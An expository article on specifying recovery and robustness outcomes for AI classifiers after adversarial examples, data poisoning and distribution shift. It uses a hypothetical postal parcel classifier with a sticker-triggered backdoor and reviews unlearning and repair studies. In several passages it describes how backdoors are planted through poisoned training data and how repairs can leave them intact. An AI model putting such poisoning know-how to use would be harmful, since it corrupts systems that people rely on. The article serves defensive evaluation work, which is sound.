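# Defining Recovery and Robustness Outcomes for AI Systems After Attacks, Data Poisoning or Distribution Shift

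## What recovery means and what has to be specified

Recovery, for an AI system, is the state the system reaches after its behaviour has been damaged by an attack, manipulated training data or a change in the data it receives. Deciding whether that state is good enough for the system to keep operating requires specifying which behaviour to measure, what to compare it with and how much loss to tolerate. Most of the vocabulary for describing recovery comes from computer security and emergency planning, and machine-learning researchers have borrowed it unevenly.

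A hypothetical postal company sorts parcels with an image classifier, a model that assigns each photograph to one of ten classes. Parcels in the "lithium battery" class may not travel by air. An outside supplier of training photographs has put a small blue sticker on some battery parcels and labelled the pictures "ordinary goods". As a result, the trained model sends almost any battery parcel with a blue sticker to the plane. The company finds out, removes the manipulated photographs, repairs the model and runs its usual test of 10,000 photographs. The model gets 96.1 per cent right, compared with 96.0 per cent before the repair.

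This is no evidence that the repair worked. None of the 10,000 test photographs shows a blue sticker, so the model scored 96.0 per cent even while the fault was active. The score also doesn't rule out new damage. Only 200 of the photographs show battery parcels, so if the repaired model misses six more of them than before, overall accuracy falls by just 0.06 of a percentage point, which a few gains in other classes would offset. Before calling the classifier recovered, the company has to know how it treats parcels with the blue sticker or similar ones. It also needs some idea of how a model that never saw the manipulated photographs would perform, how many missed batteries are tolerable, and whether the repair will still work next month.

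### Robustness, resilience and recovery

Robustness concerns how a system performs during the event. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines a robust system as one that maintains its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. It is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been revising. NIST adds that the system should still behave in ways that limit harm to people in unexpected settings. For example, a parcel sorter that cannot make out a photograph would meet this requirement by passing the parcel to a human instead of guessing.

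Resilience covers a longer period, and its definitions differ on what happens during that period. The same NIST chapter defines a resilient system first as one that withstands unexpected adverse events, or keeps its functions and degrades "safely and gracefully" where it must, and then as one that can return to normal function afterwards. A system can meet either definition without the other. For example, a model that collapses under attack but is restored from a clean copy within the hour meets only the second. NIST's entry for *cyber resiliency* covers both, using the verbs anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. ISO's *Security and resilience* (2025), the current vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines resilience as the ability to absorb and adapt in a changing environment, with no mention of returning to normal function. It defines robustness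 as the ability to withstand adverse conditions.

The broad sense, in which a resilient system withstands what it can, adapts, and recovers from the rest, is more useful for AI. Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, divide the process into planning, absorbing the disturbance, recovering and adapting. Their literature review found papers that used "resilience" to mean only robustness to adversarial attacks, others that used it to mean only robustness to hardware faults, and work on changing data that compared only speeds of recovery. Readers therefore learn very little when a model is called "resilient" without a definition.

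ISO defines recovery as the provision of the policies, procedures and processes necessary to bring back a "normal state of health, mind or strength". This definition describes the work, but a team can follow every procedure and still end up with a bad model, so anyone judging a repaired model needs a word for the result. Here, recovery means the state reached after the repair. A specification has to define the normal state, which ISO's phrase leaves open.

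### The kinds of event

An attacker can manipulate inputs while the model is in use. The attacker creates an adversarial example by adding a perturbation ε, often too small for a person to notice, to an input x so that the model's output f(x + ε) differs from f(x). The attack does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Once the attacker stops, performance on ordinary inputs is therefore the same as before, but the model remains vulnerable to further attacks.

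Data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data, differs in that it changes the weights, so the damage remains after the attacker has gone. The postal company's problem is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in this case the blue sticker.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, and it can happen without an attacker. Moskalenko and colleagues distinguish three forms according to which probability changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, sellers may adopt new packaging, but the correct label for a battery doesn't change. In concept drift, P(y|x) itself changes, as when a new rule allows small batteries on planes and so changes the correct label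 for an old photograph of one. In prior-probability shift, the mix of classes, P(y), changes, as when batteries go from 2 to 10 per cent of parcels before Christmas.

Diagnosis matters because the operator wants the model to adapt to real drift, but adapting to poisoned data can damage it. If a model keeps learning from incoming data, an attacker can feed it false examples that look like real changes in the world, and according to Moskalenko and colleagues, existing drift detectors cannot distinguish these examples from real drift.

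An AI agent pursues a task by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments, so part of the harm it causes can lie outside the model. If an agent deletes a customer database, the recovery outcome has to cover both whether the database has been restored and how the agent acts after it is restored or retrained, because fixing one does not fix the other.

### The parts of an outcome statement

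A complete outcome statement gives readers enough detail to check the verdict without consulting its writer. It names the system, the event and the affected domain, which is the set of inputs on which the event damages the system's behaviour. It specifies a baseline, or reference level, and a comparison group of other models or unaffected cases, which helps to separate the effect of the event or repair from ordinary variation. It also states the outcome measures, the pass mark for each measure, the certainty required that it has been met, and the time window.

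Suppose the postal company photographs 500 battery parcels twice, once with the blue sticker and once without. With the sticker, the repaired model labels 420 as batteries, 20 as ordinary goods and 60 as something else. Without it, the figures are 475, 15 and 10. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the system does what the attacker wants. Here that is the 20 stickered parcels labelled as ordinary goods, or 4 per cent of the 500. Before the repair, the rate was 98 per cent.

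The repaired model meets the company's three conditions: the attack success rate must be at most 5 per cent; it must be no more than 2 percentage points above the share of comparison cases that the model classifies as ordinary goods; and accuracy on the usual test may fall by at most 1 percentage point. Each row below changes only one part of the statement.

| Part | As the company wrote it | One change | What happens to the verdict |
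|---|---|---|---|
| System and event | The classifier at the sorting centre, after the sticker poisoning | Every copy of the classifier, including those on hand-held scanners | Fails: the scanners still run the poisoned version |
| Affected domain | Battery parcels with a blue sticker | Battery parcels with any small coloured sticker | Fails: with green stickers, 45 of 500 go through as ordinary goods (9 per cent) |
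| Baseline | Accuracy before the repair, 96.0 per cent | The best model the company can now train, 97.4 per cent | Fails: 96.1 per cent is 1.3 points lower |
| Comparison group | The same parcels without the sticker (3 per cent called ordinary goods) | Ten models that never saw the manipulated photographs, shown the stickered parcels (1.6 per cent on average) | Fails: the gap grows from 1 point to 2.4 |
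| Outcome measure | Share labelled "ordinary goods" | Share correctly labelled "battery" | Fails: 84 per cent with the sticker, 95 per cent without |
| Pass mark | At most 5 per cent in the sample | At most 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence | Fails: 20 out of 500 leaves a true rate of almost 6 per cent possible |
| Time window | One test within 14 days of discovery | A second test after 30 days of routine updates | Fails: the rate has risen to 12 per cent |

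The row on comparison groups is the easiest to get wrong. The repair has made the model worse at recognising batteries in general, with or without stickers. Comparing the repaired model's results on parcels with and without stickers misses this loss, because performance fell in both groups, and so the model looks nearly clean. The outcome measure also counts sixty misclassified stickered parcels as successes for the repair, because the model put them in a wrong class other than the one the attacker wanted.

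Changes can also favour the company. If staff open every parcel with a sticker, the sorting service may be safe even with a classifier that fails every row. The company could then legitimately claim that the service is safe, but the same claim about the classifier would be false. NIST's framework leaves the choice of metrics and the precise thresholds to human judgement, so it provides no number that would settle such questions. The company has to finalise the statement before it sees the results, because a team that can adjust seven parts afterwards can nearly always find a version that its system passes.

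Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, wrote something close to a full outcome statement in formulas, for classifiers facing adversarial examples. They start from the usual view of robustness as a game: the defender releases a model, the attacker manipulates inputs, and the defender wins if the error stays below a tolerated level both under attack and on clean inputs. A defender who loses has simply lost, and the rules contain nothing about repair. Dai and colleagues thought this a poor fit for a world in which people keep inventing attacks; in earlier work they had found that the best defence, tested on a wide range of attacks, kept only 3.3 per cent robustness against the worst of them. So they added time. Let L be the model's error under a set of attacks, and t′ the moment at which the attacker learns a new kind. A resilient defence then meets four conditions:

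- at t′, L under the attacks known earlier is at most δ₁
- at t′, L with the new attack included is at most δ₂, where δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁
- at t′ + Δt, after an update, L with the new attack included is at most δ₁
- at all times, error on unmanipulated inputs is at most δ₃

In this example, δ₁ is 10 per cent, δ₂ is 40 per cent, δ₃ is 5 per cent and Δt is seven days. A model passes if its error jumps to 35 per cent on the day of the new attack and falls to 9 per cent within the week, provided its clean error stays at, say, 4 per cent. If the same fall takes ten days, the model fails even though it ends in the same state. It also fails if the update reduces the error to 9 per cent but raises clean error to 8 per cent. The second condition concerns robustness to a new attack, and the third concerns recovery.

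The formulas do not include the system's earlier performance. A model whose error under attack rose from 2 per cent last month to 9 per cent today still satisfies them. Their thresholds are fixed minimum requirements, which are only one of the baselines a specification could use.

### Four candidate baselines

In a variant of the postal case, sellers also switched to opaque bags while the model was poisoned, and these bags make batteries harder for any classifier to recognise. In January, before the poisoning and the new bags, the company's model recognised 97 per cent of battery parcels. The repaired model, which was trained on a few photographs of the new bags, recognises 93 per cent.

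Whether the model, now at 93 per cent, has recovered depends on the baseline. It is still below its level before the event, 97 per cent. But it is above the 92 per cent it would have reached without the poisoning, since the bags would still have appeared and lowered its performance. It is below the best level attainable under present conditions, because the company could reach 95 per cent with a proper set of new photographs. If the airline requires a fixed minimum of 90 per cent, the model passes.

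All four verdicts are correct because they address different questions and need different evidence. Comparing performance with its level before the event requires good records, and the comparison is fair only if conditions have stayed the same. After poisoning, there may be no healthy level to compare with. A model trained on manipulated data from the start never had a healthy state, so the 96.0 per cent in the company's files is the score of a faulty model. The company might use an earlier version of the classifier as the baseline, if it kept one from before the first bad photograph.

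Comparing a system with the level it would have had without the event isolates the harm the attack did, which a court or an insurer would probably ask about. Evaluators can't observe that level, so they have to estimate it from a comparison group. After poisoning, they usually use a clean retrain, which is a model trained from scratch by the same procedure with all manipulated data removed. The company can use the best attainable level to judge whether more work would be worthwhile, but a system that has recovered by this standard can stop counting as recovered when a better training method appears, even if the system hasn't changed.

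A fixed minimum has the clearest link to how a system is used and the longest history in business continuity, the discipline of keeping an organisation working through disruptions. ISO's vocabulary includes a minimum business continuity objective, the lowest level of products or services acceptable to the organisation, and a recovery time objective, the time frame for resuming disrupted activities at a specified minimum capacity. That time must be shorter than the maximum tolerable period of disruption, after which the harm becomes unacceptable. These terms need care when applied to AI, because the minimum objective is meant for the emergency. In its guide to the continuity standard ISO 22301, the British standards body BSI (2024) says that it applies "during a disruption". The postal company might accept 90 per cent for two weeks while staff check parcels by hand, but want 95 per cent before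 ending the manual checks. The specification needs to state both levels and the date for each, because stating only the lower one makes the emergency level permanent.

### Return, acceptable level or improvement

The choice of baseline depends on what recovery is for, and people disagree about that. The most familiar answer is a return to the former state, as in NIST's "return to normal function". This has practical advantages, since people have already tested and approved the former state, other systems depend on its behaviour, and a restored copy needs little new justification. Continuity planners describe how far back to go with a "recovery point objective", which ISO defines as the point to which an activity's data is restored so that the activity can resume. The latest back-up is the best one after a power cut, but after poisoning it may contain the poison, and going back far enough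 to avoid the poison also discards everything legitimate that the model has learned since.

Others aim for an acceptable level. NIST's definition of information system resilience asks that a system recover to "an effective operational posture" in a time frame that suits its mission, because restoring the last few points of performance may take weeks during which nobody has the service. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) merged NIST's definitions into one for AI, which allows degraded operation during the disruption but requires "full operational capabilities" afterwards. A system that used to reach 97 per cent and recovers to 93 could therefore meet NIST's definition but not the paper's.

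Disaster planners want more than either. UNDRR's *Recovery* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines recovery as "restoring or improving" what a disaster damaged, so as to avoid or reduce future risk. UNDRR's *Build back better* (2017) describes using reconstruction to increase resilience. A town that rebuilds its houses at the same height on the same flood plain has returned to its former state but is as vulnerable to flooding as before.

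For AI systems under attack, this argument is stronger than the analogy suggests. In the setting that Dai and colleagues describe, the set of attacks the attacker knows only grows, so a model restored with identical weights faces an attacker who has learned how to beat it. If L counts the worst attack in the set, the restored model's error cannot be lower than it was before the event. If the new attack works, the error will be higher, and an exact return to the former state leaves the system worse off against present threats. Distribution shift supports improvement less directly, because the old state may be useless after the world has changed, but no one is waiting to exploit it.

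Resilience trades off against normal performance, and there is no natural point at which to stop demanding more resilience. Moskalenko and colleagues report a formula in which designers choose the system's settings g to maximise ηJ(g) + (1 − η)R(g). J is performance under normal conditions, R is resilience under disturbance, and η, between 0 and 1, is the weight on normal performance. Someone has to choose η, and a company that sets it low to satisfy its security team may end up with a classifier that resists adversarial stickers but misroutes ordinary parcels.

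A specification can set a different goal for each outcome measure, so it does not have to choose only one of the three. After a deliberate attack, it is reasonable to ask for a return to the old level, or an acceptable one, on ordinary parcels, and for better resistance to the route the attacker used. That improvement also needs a measure and a pass mark, because "more secure than before" cannot be tested. The postal company can check a condition such as "at most 5 per cent of battery parcels with any small coloured sticker go through as ordinary goods". Its repaired model does not yet meet this condition, since 9 per cent of battery parcels with green stickers still go through.

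## Choosing the baseline after data poisoning

The postal company's score of 96.0 per cent comes from the poisoned model. On battery parcels with a blue sticker, nearly any repair looks successful compared with that model. On other parcels, the score may be slightly too low as a baseline, because false labels can also make a model less accurate on ordinary cases.

The old score misleads in the opposite direction if the test photographs came from the same supplier. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test photographs show a stickered battery labelled "ordinary goods". The poisoned model is marked correct on all 100 because it has learned the false label. A perfectly repaired model calls them batteries, so its measured accuracy falls by 1 percentage point. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, point out that an operator cannot distinguish this fall from real damage to the model, since both appear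 as lost accuracy.

Researchers therefore usually compare a repaired model with a clean retrain and test both on correctly labelled inputs. A gap between the two comes from the poison, the repair or chance. Training is partly random, so two clean retrains also differ. The company needs several of them to know how large a gap chance can produce.

### Matching a retrained model or giving correct answers

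The retrained model became a baseline through privacy work. When a customer asks a company to delete her photographs, the company can use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it, usually without full retraining. The result should be indistinguishable from a model trained without her photographs. Her photographs were probably correct, so a model trained without them may perform slightly worse, and the unlearned model should then show the same drop in performance.

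Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) illustrate this standard in *MUBox*, a comparison of 23 unlearning methods. They removed 1,000 images of one class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and retrained a model on the rest. The retrained model still classified 93.4 per cent of the removed images correctly, because it had learned from the 4,000 remaining images of that class. Its accuracy is the target, so an unlearning method that reduced accuracy on the removed images to zero missed by 93.4 percentage points, even though zero looks like thorough forgetting.

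After poisoning, the operator wants correct outputs on the affected domain. The repaired model should classify a stickered battery as a battery, whether or not it resembles a retrained model. If the operator has found every manipulated photograph, a model retrained on the remaining data is clean, so correct outputs and similarity to the retrained model are equivalent standards. If some are still undiscovered, the retrained model learns from them, and a repair that matches it perfectly reproduces the backdoor.

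### Corrected and retained accuracy

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, built a formal setting for the case in which some of the poison is still undiscovered. S_tr is the training data and S_m is the manipulated part of it. The operator has identified only a subset S_f of S_m, and the identified fraction is

α = |S_f| / |S_m|

If the supplier manipulated 500 photographs and the company has found 400 of them, α is 0.8. Goel and colleagues assume that S_f is a uniform random sample of S_m, which is what staff would obtain by inspecting randomly chosen photographs. A repair procedure U takes the poisoned model, S_tr and S_f, and produces a repaired model M_u. The affected domain, D_m, includes inputs the model has never seen, such as every future battery parcel with a blue sticker. Two quantities describe the result:

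- corrected accuracy, Acc_corr(U, α) = P(M_u(x) = y | x ∈ D_m), is the share of inputs in the affected domain that the repaired model classifies correctly
- retained accuracy, Acc_retain(U, α) = P(M_u(x) = y | x ∉ D_m), is the same share for all other inputs

Here y is the true label, regardless of the labels in the training data. Corrected accuracy is stricter than the attack success rate because it counts every wrong class as an error, not only the attacker's target class.

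The reference value for both quantities comes from the clean retrain, which leaves out all of S_m. Goel and colleagues propose ranking repair methods by the smallest α at which corrected accuracy reaches a constant fraction, "say 0.9", of the clean retrain's. If the clean retrain scores 95 per cent, the threshold is 85.5 per cent, and a method that reaches it with α = 0.1 ranks above one that needs α = 0.8. This threshold would be lax as a safety requirement, because the clean retrain misclassifies 5 stickered batteries in 100, while a model at the threshold misclassifies 14.5. An operator should therefore decide separately how much loss to tolerate.

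### How much poison the operator has to find

Goel and colleagues tested five repair methods at ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and PCam, a set of lymph-node scans classified by whether they show tumour tissue. To plant a backdoor, they took 1 per cent of the training images, turned 0.3 per cent of each image's pixels white near the bottom right corner, and relabelled the images as class zero. In a second kind of manipulation, on the two CIFAR sets, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10 (10 per cent of the training data) and half the maples and half the oaks in CIFAR-100 (1 per cent). They ran each experiment with three random seeds and measured accuracy on unseen images.

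Retraining from scratch without the identified poison gave the best corrected accuracy when α was 1. Against the backdoor, it brought no improvement when α was below 0.8, and even at 0.8 it did not remove the fault.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker manipulates 500 of the 50,000 training images. At α = 0.8, the operator deletes 400 of them, leaving 100 among 49,500 clean images. All 100 carry the white pattern and the label zero. They show different things, such as cats, ships and trucks, so the pattern is the one feature they share, and learning it is the easiest way for a new model to fit their labels. No clean image has the pattern with a different label, so nothing in the data contradicts the rule that the white pattern means class zero. Retraining from scratch doesn't help, because the remaining data still supports that rule. Goel and colleagues found similar trends in further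 runs that poisoned only 0.2 per cent of the training data, which is 100 images, so the 100 left after deletion are enough for the attack to work.

Label confusion responds differently, because correctly labelled images of the same class counteract the mislabelled ones. Of the 5,000 cats in CIFAR-10, 2,500 keep the label "cat" and 2,500 are labelled "dog". If the operator removes half of the false labels, 1,250 remain alongside 2,500 true ones, so the wrong share falls from a half to a third. Accordingly, retraining improved steadily as α rose. With the fewest false labels, the confusion barely affected unseen images, but the repaired models still misclassified images from their training data, so Goel and colleagues recommend testing on unseen images and training images separately.

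One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), did remove the backdoor with only a tenth of the poison identified. SSD estimates how strongly each weight in the model affects the error on the identified poison and the error on the remaining data. It then shrinks the weights for which the ratio of the first to the second exceeds a threshold. SSD does no further training, so the model can't relearn the trigger from the undiscovered poison. It took 1.8 minutes on average, compared with 49.9 for retraining.

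SSD also reduced accuracy on everything else. Averaged over the values of α, retained accuracy fell by 8.94 points from 90.52 per cent on CIFAR-10, and by 3.25 points from 73.79 per cent on CIFAR-100. SSD did not help with label confusion. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights had extreme ratios after the backdoor attack, some around 800, while no ratio reached 200 after label confusion. SSD can remove a backdoor that sits in a few weights, but confusion between cats and dogs seems to be spread across too many weights to be removed this way.

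A second method, Scrub, also worked well on the PCam scans when little of the poison had been identified. Scrub pushes the model away from the false labels, and because PCam has only two classes, this moves it towards the correct ones. The company's classifier has ten classes, so the company could not rely on getting the same result.

### What later work measured against

*Potion* improved on SSD with a more stable estimate of which weights matter and a rule for when to stop shrinking them. On Goel and colleagues' benchmark, its method healed an average of 93.72 per cent of the poison, compared with 83.41 for SSD and 40.68 for retraining without the identified poison. It also cut the average loss of ordinary accuracy from 5.68 points to 1.41.

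Schoepf and colleagues use two baselines, expressing healing as a percentage of the clean retrain's result and measuring lost accuracy against the poisoned model. The poisoned model already classifies some triggered images correctly, so it scores 18.24 per cent on healing before any repair. Measured from that starting level, the new method closes about 92 per cent of the gap to the clean retrain, and partial retraining closes about 27 per cent.

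Measuring damage against the poisoned model is harmless if the poison never affected ordinary accuracy. In *Potion* it barely did, since retraining changed accuracy by 0.04 points. But Goel and colleagues found that retraining raised retained accuracy by 0.75 points on CIFAR-10, and measuring a repair against the poisoned model hides a shortfall of that size. The remedy, given in the subtitle of *TARE* (2026), is to measure "a Never-Poisoned Twin" before judging the damage done by a backdoor defence.

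Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, judged repairs against a fixed pass mark instead of a retrained model. A repair succeeds if the model puts fewer than 5 per cent of the attacked test inputs in the attacker's class. Their method starts from a single image that the model gets wrong. It changes the image's label, blurs or rotates the image, and finds training images whose estimated influence on the prediction then drops sharply. The operator then retrains without those training images. Repairs made this way passed in all six combinations of attack and dataset, while those using the best competing detectors passed in three.

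Witches' Brew is an attack that adds faint changes to training images and leaves their labels alone, and Pawelczyk and colleagues had found it very hard to unlearn. On CIFAR-10 the method flagged only 19.4 per cent of the poisoned images, but retraining without the flagged images cut the attack's success to zero. Retraining without the other 80.6 per cent of the poison left it at 100 per cent. A few of the poisoned images seem to have caused nearly all of the attack's effect, in which case α is a poor measure of a repair's progress. The comparison is not quite even, because only 3.3 per cent of the flagged images were poisoned. The successful retrain therefore also dropped roughly 2,800 clean images, while the unsuccessful one dropped none. Another attack in the same tests, a faint pattern spread over the whole image, survived unless the operator removed nearly all the poison, so no single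 value of α is safe for every attack.

*MUBox* avoids this difficulty by assuming that the operator has identified all the poison, so the clean retrain is available as the baseline. In one test, it added a small patch to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and relabelled them as class zero. Most methods then removed the backdoor and kept ordinary accuracy, but five did not, including one that produced a model that put every image in class zero. Results were less consistent with flipped labels. One method left the false labels largely in place when there were 2,500, but struck the best balance of any method when there were 5,000.

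In *MUBox*, the model retrained on clean data had an attack success rate of about 10 per cent. A tenth of the test images belonged to class zero, the attacker's target, and the measure counted the model's correct answers on them as successful attacks. By this measure, even a flawless model would exceed a 5 per cent limit. An operator should leave the target class out of the test or count only misclassified inputs, as *Δ-Influence* does.

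Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, deal with a company that has already deleted the data it wants its model to forget. Their method, RELOAD, relies on the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the model's total error. The total error is a sum over training samples, so if the company saved the gradient for all its data at the end of training, subtraction recovers the missing part:

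∇L(forgotten data) = ∇L(all data) − ∇L(remaining data)

RELOAD takes one step that raises the error on the data to be forgotten, resets the weights most closely tied to that data, and then continues training the model on the remaining data. In a test with 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it reached high corrected accuracy when only ten of them had been identified. On CIFAR-100, a slower method called Bad Teacher did better, although it had performed poorly in Goel and colleagues' tests.

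The stated aim of this part of the work is to approximate the clean retrain. The CIFAR-10 result is surprising because RELOAD's last step uses data that still contain 90 poisoned images. When Goel and colleagues trained a poisoned model further on such data, the backdoor mostly survived. An operator would want to test whether the result holds for the attack they suffered, and to check separately that later updates don't bring the backdoor back.

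Some work on faulty data still uses the privacy standard. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) compares ways to correct noisy labels. Its ideal is a model retrained without the noisy samples that a filter identified. If the filter misses some, that ideal is only a partial retrain, because the missed samples remain in the training data.

### One repaired model against three baselines

The postal company can compare its repaired classifier with all three kinds of model. The numbers here are illustrative. The supplier manipulated 500 of 50,000 training photographs, and the company's first search found 400. The company trained a new model without those 400 but did not deploy it. The supplier later gave the company a complete list of the manipulated photographs, and the company trained a clean model without any of the 500. It measures corrected accuracy on the 500 battery parcels with blue stickers,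 and retained accuracy on its usual test of 10,000 photographs.

| Model | Corrected accuracy | Retained accuracy | Verdict on the repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired model | 84 per cent | 96.1 per cent | |
| Poisoned model | 1 per cent | 96.0 per cent | Much improved: 83 points higher with stickers, 0.1 higher elsewhere |
| Partial retrain (400 photographs removed) | 6 per cent | 96.3 per cent | Fails the privacy standard: 78 points away from the model it should match |
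| Clean retrain (500 photographs removed) | 95 per cent | 96.6 per cent | Not recovered: 0.88 of the clean retrain's corrected accuracy, and 0.5 points lower elsewhere |

The middle verdict is perverse because the repaired model fails for recognising batteries that the partial retrain sends to the plane, while a repair that left the backdoor intact would have passed. The company could also use the same figures to say, accurately, that its repair beats full retraining by 78 points, but the data for that retraining included 100 poisoned photographs.

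Only a comparison with the clean retrain shows how far the repaired model is from full recovery. The threshold is 0.9 times the retrain's score of 95 per cent, or 428 of the 500 parcels, and the repaired model got 420 right. Sampling error could explain the eight-parcel gap, so the company needs a larger test before it concludes that the repair failed. A comparison with the poisoned model would hide the half-point loss elsewhere and make the repair look like a slight gain.

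### When no clean retrain is available

A clean retrain requires the full list of manipulated data. Researchers have that list because they manipulated the data themselves. After a real attack, the company seldom has it, and a model it believes to be a clean retrain may still have been trained on some of that data. The cost of a second training run can also rule out a clean retrain, particularly for large models.

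Companies can prepare for retraining by splitting the training data into shards and training a separate model on each, so that they only have to retrain the models whose shards contained poison. This saves little time when the poison is scattered across every shard, because every model then has to be retrained. In *MUBox*, removing 1,000 images with five shards took 96.5 per cent of the time of a full retrain, and accuracy before any unlearning was 83.82 per cent, against 93.24 per cent for a single model.

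The company can use less compute by training two small proxy classifiers, one with the known poison and one without, and using the difference between them to estimate what the poison did to the large model. If the small clean classifier recognises stickered batteries almost as well as plain ones, a large clean one probably would too. The estimate depends on both sizes learning the trigger equally readily, which nobody has established for the company's model. Proxies are even less reliable for testing a repair. Schoepf and colleagues report that SSD-type methods work better and more consistently in larger models, so a repair that ruins the small classifier might work on the large one. Both proxies also contain any poison the company hasn't discovered.

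An earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, can serve as the baseline at no extra cost if the company kept a clean one. This works for models that learn from dated batches of new data. A model that makes many passes over one mixed collection is exposed to the poisoned data during the first pass, so its later checkpoints can't serve as a clean baseline. A clean checkpoint can also be so outdated that it sets too low a standard. If the January copy recognises only 90 per cent of batteries because it was never trained on images of the new opaque bags, a badly repaired model that recognises 91 per cent appears to have recovered.

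The company can also use trusted data, such as photographs that its own staff took and labelled. A reference model trained on 3,000 of these will be weaker than a clean retrain on 49,500, so beating it is little evidence that a repair has worked, though falling below it is good evidence that the repair has failed. Trusted photographs can also help with the repair itself. When *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) cannot reconstruct a compact trigger, it briefly trains the model on clean data new to the model. This suppressed all the attacks it tested except one, which used a stealthy trigger that covered the whole image. As a test set, trusted photographs without stickers can't show whether a sticker still triggers the attack, and neither can the company's usual 10,000.

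Staff can fill that gap by making corrupted examples. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) repair models whose original training data are gone, using a small set of examples that imitate the suspected corruption. They report that this nearly eliminates backdoors. The method depends on staff suspecting the right kind of corruption.

If the affected domain is unknown, the company cannot calculate corrected accuracy. Goel and colleagues name two such situations. First, an attacker may want to lower accuracy everywhere. Every input is then affected, so the company has no unaffected inputs on which to measure retained accuracy and has to compare overall accuracy with that of a trusted reference model. Second, the attacker may hide the true target, and the company learns of it through one misrouted parcel. Staff can work outwards from that parcel by changing the sticker's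 colour, size and position, trying other classes of goods, and noting where errors rise above the rate for the same parcels without stickers. They can also run the repaired model and a reference model on the same stream of parcels and open those on which the two disagree. Neither search finds a trigger that staff did not try and that did not appear in the stream. The outcome statement should therefore list the variations that staff tested and claim recovery only for those.

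## Choosing the baseline and comparison group after distribution shift

Poisoning leaves the parcels unchanged, so the company can ask how a clean model would handle them, but distribution shift changes the parcels themselves. Suppose opaque bags are now the classifier's only problem. It recognised 97 per cent of battery parcels in January, but recognises only 85 per cent of those in the bags. Part of the 12-point fall may be because the model never learned what batteries look like in these bags, which new training photographs can fix. But batteries in opaque bags may also be harder for any model to recognise. If so, no repair can reach 97 per cent, and every repair will fail a specification that requires it.

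When the new data are easier, comparing a model with its own earlier score can hide the harm caused by the shift. If sellers print a large battery symbol on the new bags, a model trained on those bags might detect 99 per cent of the batteries. An old model that still detects 97 per cent then looks unharmed, although it misses three times as many batteries as the newly trained model.

One way to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity is to grade test images by how much they confuse models. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gave each image a confusion score based on the probabilities that models assign to the classes. Shifted test sets contained more high-confusion images, which was a major reason for their lower accuracy. However, the score reflects patterns learned from the old training data, so an image can score as confusing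 just because it is unfamiliar.

People provide a more independent check. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) restricts its natural shifts to test sets that people had reviewed for correct labels. It also cites an experiment in which people were about as accurate on one shifted set as on the original. If the company's staff can still recognise batteries from photographs of opaque bags, the photographs contain enough information, and a better model should be able to use it. If staff struggle too, the old score may be out of reach, but this is weaker evidence because a model may pick up cues that people miss.

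### Training and testing on old or new data

The most direct way to find out what score is attainable is to train another model. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) presents ten datasets with realistic shifts, such as new hospitals, cameras and users, and describes several ways to obtain a reference score for each. The first word in each comparison's name gives the data the reference model is trained on, and the last gives the data it is tested on, with "train" meaning the old data and "test" the new data.

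In a train-to-train comparison, the reference score comes from training and testing on old data, like the company's 97 per cent. The company then tests the same model on the new data, which holds the model constant and avoids having to train another. But the two test sets differ, so the gap between the scores may reflect differences in difficulty as well as the model's unfamiliarity with the new data. This matters little when the old and new data are interchangeable. One WILDS dataset divides 323 wildlife cameras at random between training and testing, so there is no reason to expect the photographs from one set to be harder. The company could make the same argument about dozens of sorting centres chosen at random, but not about January and December.

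A test-to-test comparison trains a second model entirely on new data and tests both models on the same new examples, so any difference in difficulty affects both. The second model needs as many labelled examples as the first had, which for the company means 50,000 photographs of bagged parcels. With fewer examples, the second model does badly for lack of data, so the shift looks less harmful than it is. Koh and colleagues could not make this comparison for any of their ten datasets.

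Mixed-to-test is a compromise. The evaluator trains the reference model on the old training set with some examples replaced by new ones, then tests both models on new examples left out of training. This keeps the test and the amount of training data constant and requires far fewer new labels. But because the reference model has to fit both old and new data, it may score below a model that specialises in the new data. This is a realistic standard for a company that still receives some transparent bags, since its model must handle both. After concept drift, the company must relabel the old photographs before mixing them in, or the reference model will learn contradictory rules about which batteries are allowed on flights.

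The choice of comparison made a large difference on GlobalWheat, a WILDS dataset in which a model finds the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. Koh and colleagues trained a detector on European fields and tested it on fields elsewhere, mostly in North America. In the train-to-train comparison, it scored 77.1 per cent on European fields and 51.2 per cent on the others, a gap of 25.9 points. For the mixed-to-test comparison, they replaced some of the European training photographs with a random half of those from elsewhere. The model trained on this mixed set scored 63.3 per cent on the other half, and the European one scored 49.6 per cent, a gap of 13.7 points.

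If a farm adapts the European detector and it scores 62 per cent on the new fields, it is 15 points short of the first reference score and about one point short of the second. Current detectors would score differently, but the same arithmetic applies.

Averages over all the new fields also hide how much the attainable level varies. The table shows three of the 21 photography sessions in the mixed-to-test comparison.

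| Fields | Detector trained on Europe | Detector trained on the mixture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian session (Usask 1) | 77.1 per cent | 78.3 per cent | 1.2 points |
| A US session (KSU 3) | 48.9 per cent | 73.3 per cent | 24.4 points |
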